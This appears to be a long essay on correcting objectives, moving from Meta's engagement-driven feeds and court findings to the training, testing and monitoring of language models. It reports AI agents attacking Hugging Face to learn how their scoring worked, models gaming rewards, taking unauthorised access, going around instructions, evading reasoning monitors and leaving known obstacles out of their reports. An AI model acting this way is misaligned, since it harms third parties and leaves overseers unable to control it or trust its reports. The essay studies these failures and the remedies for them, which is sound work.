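Courts have since examined what the company, now called Meta, knew about its effects on teenagers. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that Meta optimizes its recommendation algorithms for engagement and time spent. LeCun had said that in about 2017 Facebook stopped optimizing for time spent. Both may be true, because he was talking about Facebook at that time and the court considered Facebook and Instagram up to 2026. If so, either the correction did not last or it never covered Instagram.

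The court's findings include several dates:

- As early as 2018, according to witnesses who discussed an internal report, Meta knew that features such as autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like".
- In June 2019 an internal study of inappropriate contact with children on Instagram found that 26% of the accounts it recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.
- In August 2022 Meta's researchers reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use.
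- In June 2023 another internal presentation stated that engagement had an especially large influence on what teenagers saw.

The second finding is a Midas problem in Russell's sense. An algorithm that recommends accounts a person is likely to engage with will recommend children's accounts to an adult who is looking for children, unless someone has programmed it not to. Meta's staff had measured the problem by 2019, so the company could not claim to be unaware of it after that.

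Bing's measure, sessions per user, would not have protected Instagram's users. A diagram in an Instagram presentation from May 2020 has an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions", and another from there to "Less Time Spent". If Meta had used sessions per user as a guardrail, it would have counted against removing notifications, including those that brought teenagers back when they would have been better off asleep.

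Two juries found against social media companies in March. In Los Angeles, a majority of jurors decided that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew that they could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately (CBS News, *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*). They awarded a young woman $6 million. In New Mexico, jurors decided that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health (KRWG, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). Meta has appealed against the Los Angeles verdict and said it would appeal against the New Mexico one, so these findings may be overturned.

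In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta still denies wrongdoing, and the settlement does not establish any. The terms would change what teenagers see and include the option of a feed that no algorithm personalizes, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. A judge still had to approve the terms when that article was published.

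The New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, did not go as far. He accepted evidence from Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, that Meta could optimize for something else, for example by asking users more often what they value or by measuring value over a long period. Narayanan found that Meta usually ran very short experiments. The Los Angeles Times article *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) reports that Biedscheid left the ranking alone because changing it would affect what content people see. Ordering that change would probably have violated the constitutional protection of free speech and Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post. He ordered other changes instead, such as a ban on push notifications to minors at certain hours. A US court may therefore be unable to replace a feed's objective even after finding that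 it harms people.

A different New Mexico jury found in September that Facebook had misled users about several matters, including its efforts against hate speech and misinformation. KANW's *New Mexico jury overwhelmingly sides with state* (2026) reports that the jury rejected some claims, including one about Facebook's statements on fact-checking. A judge then imposed a $25 billion penalty, which Meta plans to appeal. The case is a reason not to take a company's word that it has corrected a problem, though it was mostly about data privacy and did not examine how Facebook ranks posts.

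### Comparing feeds

None of these cases isolates the effect of the objective. The New Mexico court found that Meta's platforms were a significant cause of a mental health crisis among teenagers, but it also said that other companies shared responsibility and that social media has many benefits. One expert estimated that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Even if the estimate is right, it compares social media with no social media, not with a feed that had a different objective.

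Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two Twitter feeds in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which predicted engagement, would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from.

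The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06) but liked its political tweets less (−0.18). These differences are modest, but they matter because Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a team that relied on those tests would have had no reason to change it. Russell's research centre paid for the study, but Milli and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

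Milli and colleagues also tested a replacement feed, made up of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other side. Asking people what they want is therefore another proxy objective with its own omissions. When they used hostility to break ties between equally popular tweets, the feed contained much less hostility and did not give users more tweets from their own side. They chose from only a small pool of tweets, so the result might be different on a real platform.

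Their study covers a single point in time, and they acknowledge that the effects may not last. They cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on users' hostility towards the other political side up to three months after the experiment began.

That result is reassuring about the direct effect of ranking on readers, but such an experiment would miss the effect that Peretti and the Polish party described. If every party makes 80% of its posts negative because the ranking rewards negativity, users switched to a chronological feed will still see those posts, because the parties write them for everybody. Both groups then get the nastier politics, so comparing them shows no difference.

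Comparing a country before and after the change is not much better. On public Facebook pages about Spanish politics, insults and threats rose by 43% in 15 months, a period that includes most of the first year of the new ranking. The period also began with violent clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier whatever Facebook did.

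## Language models corrected before and after release

Facebook's points system was a few lines long, so staff could argue about whether a comment should count for more than a like. Developers of large language models have no such formula. They combine human ratings, written rules, automatic checks and many practice tasks, then run tests to help them decide whether to release the resulting model.

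### How developers put the objective together

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text, and train it further on good answers from people or other models. Then they use reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the answers the model writes.

People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers usually ask them to compare a sample in pairs. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. It gives each answer a number *r*, and a common method fits these numbers so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

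1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, a person should choose A about 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this score then serves as an objective for training the language model. If raters tend to prefer confident mistakes to hesitant truths, the reward model will learn to score confident mistakes highly.

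Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI has a Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Constitution. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets the goal that its models consistently behave in line with the Constitution. Such a document affects training only when someone turns it into example answers or scoring instructions.

For some tasks, an automatic grader scores the model's work. The grader may be a short program that checks whether repaired code runs, or another language model that reads the answer. Developers call the task, its tools and its grader together an environment.

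OpenAI rewards a model for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and popular with users. It gives each source of reward a weight and admits that every signal "has its quirks". Before a release, it tests the new model on sets of questions, checks its safety, asks experienced staff to talk to it and runs an A/B test with a small number of users.

The signals and their weights change from one update to the next, and the objective can also change during a run. In February 2026 Anthropic's engineers noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was earning rewards without completing its tasks. They discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The run therefore ended with a different objective from the one it started with,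 so even the narrowest sense of "fixed" does not always fit current practice.

Once a model is in use, its network normally stays the same until the next update. But the developer can still change the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Users give instructions too. Someone who asks ChatGPT to be blunt is telling it their preferences at run-time, so by Russell's test language models are partly outside the standard model. How well a language model follows such a request still depends on its training.

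### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of what followed. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful content. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT responded by celebrating hunger.

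In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. According to its second, published on May 2, the company had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

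Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one. Adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings shifts the scores 2 points towards the flattering answer, and another change does the same. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 1 point higher, but with both, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher. A team that tests the changes separately will miss this reversal.

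OpenAI tested the combined model before release. It scored well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test liked it. But the A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ones. This is much like testing a crime model against the arrests it was trained on. OpenAI had correctly stated in its Model Spec that it didn't want sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time, but none of the tests for release measured it.

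Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the numbers over their impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI corrected the model in about five days, whereas Facebook took nearly two years to partly correct its feed. The release began on a Thursday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had an old version ready, users could easily see the fault, and the company was willing to withdraw a version that had done well in its A/B test. The rollback could not undo whatever people had already done on the model's advice.

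Most of the remedies in the second account were changes to the tests. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the numbers looked good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In the first account, OpenAI also promised to change the objective, including by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not say in either account whether it kept the thumbs signal. Long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, with a weakness similar to that of Bing's sessions per user, since someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

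### Faults found in 2026

By 2026 developers were training models to work alone for hours or days, and they worried most that the models would do things nobody had authorized. The table covers six cases and is based mostly on the companies' own accounts.

| Case | How the company found the fault | Before harm? | What the remedy changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview games its rewards, February | Signs during training | Yes | Objective |
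| OpenAI's long-running model ignores limits, before July | Monitored use by staff | Mostly | Training, constraints and tests |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | Investigation after the attack | No | Constraints, tests and reward models |
| Claude models enter real computer systems during tests, disclosed in July | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | No | Mainly constraints |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its instructions, September | Internal tests | Yes | OpenAI cancelled the release |
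| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet, September | Automatic monitor | Apparently | Constraints |

### Impossible tasks

The best outside evidence is about the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these.

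OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack was aimed mainly at learning how the scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers.

They were also mistaken about the scoring. Within hours, some agents had found a way to produce answers that the scoring program would have accepted. But they believed the program would also read the record of their work and disqualify any answer they had obtained improperly. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up this check, so much of the agents' effort went into getting around a rule that didn't exist. Russell's standard model assumes that the machine's objective is known, but these agents were acting on a guess about theirs. Engineers who correct a scoring program may also need to correct what the agents believe about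 it.

METR's check has limits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR says the report notes any important redactions. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. It also says the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its edits to the report, though it stands by its conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's remedies, so the report is good evidence of what went wrong but doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed it.

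In cybersecurity trials run by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute judged that some tasks were difficult or impossible as configured (UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*).

Broken tasks also do damage during training. Anthropic has found that environments that allow cheating, or that a model can only solve by cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. By the spring of 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the system. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. However, human reviewers had mistaken some automatic warnings for false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training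 too long.

To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model had done nothing as severe, and neither had several of Anthropic's public models. This is fairly strong evidence that rewarding cheating can cause much wider misbehaviour. But all 80 environments were faulty, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a smaller share of faulty ones would do in ordinary training.

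Anthropic's engineers had also tried adding a term to the objective, as LeCun recommends. They rewarded Mythos Preview for honesty, but this reward was a proxy too, and the model learned to exploit it by piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers.

### Watching models at work

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fault that pre-deployment tests missed and that appeared only when staff used a model for real work. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they reached a limit on what they could access, but this one often kept looking for a way past it.

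In one case, OpenAI staff told the model to report its results only on the company's internal chat. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for public submissions, and the model followed those instead. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the idea. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by an Anthropic model. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but OpenAI could not make the information secret again.

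OpenAI paused access to the model. It then trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause its work. After these changes, OpenAI restored access for some staff.

When OpenAI published this account on July 20, it said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That statement was about use by staff, and did not cover an evaluation the week before in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the most advanced reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which models used tools. Anthropic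 had a similar gap. It had been strengthening its security since April, but says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by other organizations.

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run longer, until August 28. During this time it strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also says it improved its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour, but gives few details, so outsiders cannot tell how much the objective changed.

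On September 20, a model in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

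These times matter because Wiener's argument applies only to machines that people cannot interfere with in time. OpenAI also ran its new monitoring on records of the July attack. The monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. But the engineers who built the monitoring already knew what this attack looked like, and agents in a recording cannot adapt to new safeguards.

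A company can also learn of a fault long before the people it affects do. On June 18 an OpenAI agent researching health spending gained access to four Australian government systems. UA.News reports that Australian authorities criticized OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell them.

### Tests made from past failures

Engineers often turn a failure into a test so that they will notice if it happens again. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without the public version's safeguards. The newer GPT-6 Astra did not try in any of the tests.

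This is a large improvement, but tests can miss a rare fault, as Intel's did with the Pentium. If a model passes all 100 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean about 300 failures among 10,000 agents.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested, which would make good test results weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

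Mowshowitz had already criticized the method in July, warning in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that a developer who keeps patching one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". His objection is stronger against a test copied from one incident, which mainly detects the same failure again, than against teaching a model to remember its instructions. That remedy deals with a cause and may prevent failures that nobody has seen yet. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address its causes.

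Developers can protect a test by keeping what it measures out of the objective. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check it for signs of cheating. If training also rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, a model could learn to leave its plans out of that reasoning. In guidelines published on September 29, OpenAI therefore said that automatic graders should not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers can still train on the reasoning by accident, as Anthropic discovered it had done in a fraction of its runs.

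### Deciding whether to release

OpenAI's September guidelines also propose safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where accidents can be catastrophic. A developer who relies on tests alone may release a model because no test has found a serious fault. A safety case requires the developer to give positive reasons for thinking the model is safe. Other people can then look for gaps in the argument, though it can still leave out a danger that nobody thought of.

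OpenAI applied the idea first to reinforcement learning and called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

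OpenAI already had rules that could delay a model because of its capabilities, even if it behaved well. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as at release for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal tests in August suggested Astra might have reached this level in cybersecurity. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then limited access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

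OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but cancelled the release in September because of the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it did not meet the requirements for staying within a task, getting permission for its actions and communicating with users. It was also more prone to deception than earlier models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). This is the clearest case of the revision loop working as engineers say it should, because tests found the fault before release and managers acted on the results, whereas they had released GPT-4o despite testers' doubts.

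Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. In its report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI says that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly for how it communicated with users, yet it released a successor that was worse in a related respect than the model already on sale. The fault may have been much milder this time, but OpenAI itself decided how much was acceptable.

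## Experiments on correcting an objective repeatedly

OpenAI and Anthropic can describe what happened after they corrected a model, but not what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can compare the two outcomes in a laboratory by training the same model with and without a correction. They also need a measure of success that was not used in training, because a correction may seem to remove a fault when it has only reduced it or made it harder to see.

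### The peak in the true score

RLHF trains a language model to score higher with a reward model, which only approximates what human raters prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much the approximation worsens the results. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true one. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these comparisons to train other reward models, nearly all of them much smaller. They then trained a language model to score well with those reward models.

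At first both scores rose. Then the true score began to fall, while the score from the reward model used in training kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimization. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of how it can start. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model then apologized persistently, and its training collapsed.

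Gao and colleagues found that this formula fits the true score during reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the true score since training began. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the trained model's answer probabilities differ from the original model's. The constant α is the benefit of moving in the direction the reward model favours, and β is how quickly that benefit wears off. As d grows, β log d (using the natural logarithm) eventually exceeds α, and the model becomes worse than it was at the start. The formula is unreliable very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

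Suppose α is 3 and β is 1. The true score peaks at a distance of about 7.4, where the gain is also about 7.4. At a distance of 20, the gain is almost zero. Whatever the values of α and β, the formula implies that the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. A team that watches only the reward model's score would see steady improvement throughout.

Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. The true score follows R = d(α − βd), which also rises and then falls. They found this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it with up to 60,000. It still fitted, so it is unlikely to describe only the data used to find it.

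Larger reward models had a lower β, so the language model could train against them for longer before the true score fell. Penalizing the language model for moving away from the original model only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted those results about as well, so the rise and fall of the true score is better established than the exact formula.

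### What the formula predicts for repeated correction

A team can collect new ratings from time to time and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If a team covers the distance d in k equal rounds, the total gain is

R = k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

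The corrections therefore add βd log k to the true score. With α at 3, β at 1 and a total distance of 20, the formula gives these gains:

| Rounds | Distance covered in each | Gain in the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 41.7 |

The first correction turns almost no gain into a large one. After that, doubling the number of rounds adds the same amount each time, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

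The corrections don't reduce the errors described by the α term, such as random noise in the reward model's scores. A team that selects high-scoring answers is partly selecting answers that scored high by luck. If noise varies as much as quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average. A new reward model has noise too, so replacing the old one doesn't solve this problem.

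### Four rounds of correction

Gao and colleagues left this prediction for others to test. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the most direct test of repeated correction so far. In each round, the latest language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, again standing in for human raters, chose the better answer in each pair. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new, much smaller reward model on these choices and trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every version of the experiment eight times.

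The new comparisons matter because the first reward model learned from the original language model's answers, and its scores become less reliable as training changes how the language model writes. Each new reward model learns from the kind of answer that the previous one scored too highly.

With only one round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from the original (a KL divergence of about 200). When Wolf and colleagues restarted from the original language model each round, the true score in the fourth round stayed positive even at that distance. The difference between the reward model's score and the true score also shrank from round to round. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

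Wolf and colleagues also compared different ways of running the loop. They got the best results by training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The fourth reward model therefore had four times as much data as the first, which would have helped even if the new comparisons had been no more relevant than the old ones. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, so at least part of the improvement came from using up-to-date answers.

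The value of extra ratings is hard to predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for how that number affects the result. A team therefore cannot use their formula to calculate how many new ratings a correction needs.

The starting point made a large difference. Restarting from the original language model in every round was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version instead, a model that had over-optimized in the early rounds did not recover, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier versions worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

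The later reward models were better, but the language model still behaved as the earlier ones had trained it to, which is a problem for LeCun's idea of correcting a machine by updating its objective. This result supports keeping an older version to return to, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. However, restarting also discards whatever the model had learned correctly.

The result also casts doubt on Gao's prediction, which assumes that every round starts where the last one stopped and works equally well. That assumption may hold if the team stops each round before the peak, but Wolf and colleagues ran a fixed number of steps, and some runs went well past the peak.

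Further rounds are also not guaranteed to settle on a good reward model. Wolf and colleagues discuss a theorem under which repeated retraining converges steadily if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet this condition, because a slight change in the reward can make a very different answer the best one.

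The experiment used a small language model, with 410 million parameters, and the simulated rater applied the same standard in every round, which human raters would not. More importantly for the Midas argument, both experiments use the simulated rater's score as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the difference between what raters choose and what people want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. Collecting more ratings would not correct this if the new raters were fooled in the same way.

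### Whether rewarded cheating spreads

A faulty objective can also affect behaviour that nobody was trying to change. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after training on an imperfect automatic reward, using a separate judge to check whether their answers were correct. Where training had raised the reward, the judge rejected a disproportionate share of the answers, so the training was creating new faults as well as leaving old ones in place.

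In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models using coding environments that Anthropic used for its own products and synthetic documents, which are texts researchers write to give a model particular knowledge or beliefs. According to the forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the team found strong and consistent misalignment outside the tasks on which the models had learned to cheat.

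The post's own experiment, which used reinforcement learning without the documents, had a different result. The model learned to cheat in certain situations and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments. But it did not become more broadly misaligned, and mostly just took rewards when they were easy to get.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports Anthropic's finding with an independent experiment in a simple environment that anyone can use. Rewarding cheating made models behave worse on separate tests, whether prompts or synthetic documents introduced the cheating. These results are averages over four or five training runs for each condition. The conflicting results may arise because cheating spreads more easily when a model has been told about it than when it stumbles on a trick during training, but there are too few experiments to be confident of this.

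Two corrections reduced the misalignment in the *Shallow Beliefs* experiment. The first was training in repaired environments, where cheating was not rewarded. The second was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present the cheating as acceptable so that the model is less likely to learn it as a form of misconduct. It leaves the faulty reward in place and is meant to limit what the model learns from it. Engineers have to use either method during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could undo the damage if they discovered the cheating months later.

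### Automating the corrections

Engineers have had more success with faults they already know how to measure. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that retrains language models to correct safety faults with little human help. The agent made models less sycophantic, less politically biased and less vulnerable to one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into complying with a harmful request).

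Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the approach on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again.

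The agents were trying to improve their scores on three to five sets of test questions, or benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one each method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which rewards improvement on all of them. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives a score of 40%. If a method fails to improve on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

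For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case, the corrected models also did better in audits, in which another AI model generates new situations to provoke the fault. This is good evidence that correction can improve behaviour beyond the tests that guided it. But the improvement varied. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap and the best for sycophancy closed only 26%, so both faults became less common but remained.

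Chen and colleagues chose faults in a way that favoured success. They picked well-studied faults with public benchmarks, and for each one they looked for a model that had the fault and the most room to improve. These are sensible choices for an experiment on correction, but they leave out finding out what was wrong, the step that took Facebook and Bing so long. The blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the evidence better.

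The unseen benchmarks were also fairly similar to the ones the agents used, because Chen and colleagues required each to test the same mechanism in a new setting. For deception, they tested whether a model lies under pressure, but not whether it lies when instructed to. A correction that reduces lying under pressure may do nothing about lying on instruction.

Using several benchmarks was essential, because agents that worked on only one corrected the test result without correcting the general fault. When a team of agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to work on, its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. For jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and none of the winning methods made much difference, on average, to the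 benchmarks its team had not seen.

Improving the scores further did not always help, even with several benchmarks. For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by their benchmark results and audited four from different parts of the ranking. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and higher is worse.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method at the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
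| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Method at or near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. For deception, the worst method left the model more deceptive than before, although its benchmark score had gone up. This flattening above the middle resembles the top of Gao's curve, where a higher score on the proxy no longer brings a better result. But with only four methods per fault, Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the benefit had stopped or only slowed, and they leave the question open.

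All ten reported methods also made the model somewhat worse at following instructions. For five faults, its instruction-following score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The safeguard against such losses rejected a method only if the fall was larger than chance could explain, in practice roughly 11 to 13 points, so it could miss a moderate decline.

Anthropic says in its summary of the study that the automated researchers closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favors the agents because they learned from every attempt, whereas the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Unlike the human researchers, Booth's participants could see how their reward functions worked and change them within an hour.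 The study does show that agents can try many more corrections than people can, at about $4 an hour.

Chen and colleagues also asked agents to correct ten faults at once, to see whether fixing one would make another worse. On a model with 72 billion parameters, the average audit score fell from 6.54 to 4.30, and the model improved on all ten faults. None of the 112 attempts in the last 80 hours of the week-long run did better. In a similar run on a smaller model, 135 of 340 attempts made the model more willing to help with something harmful, though usually only slightly.

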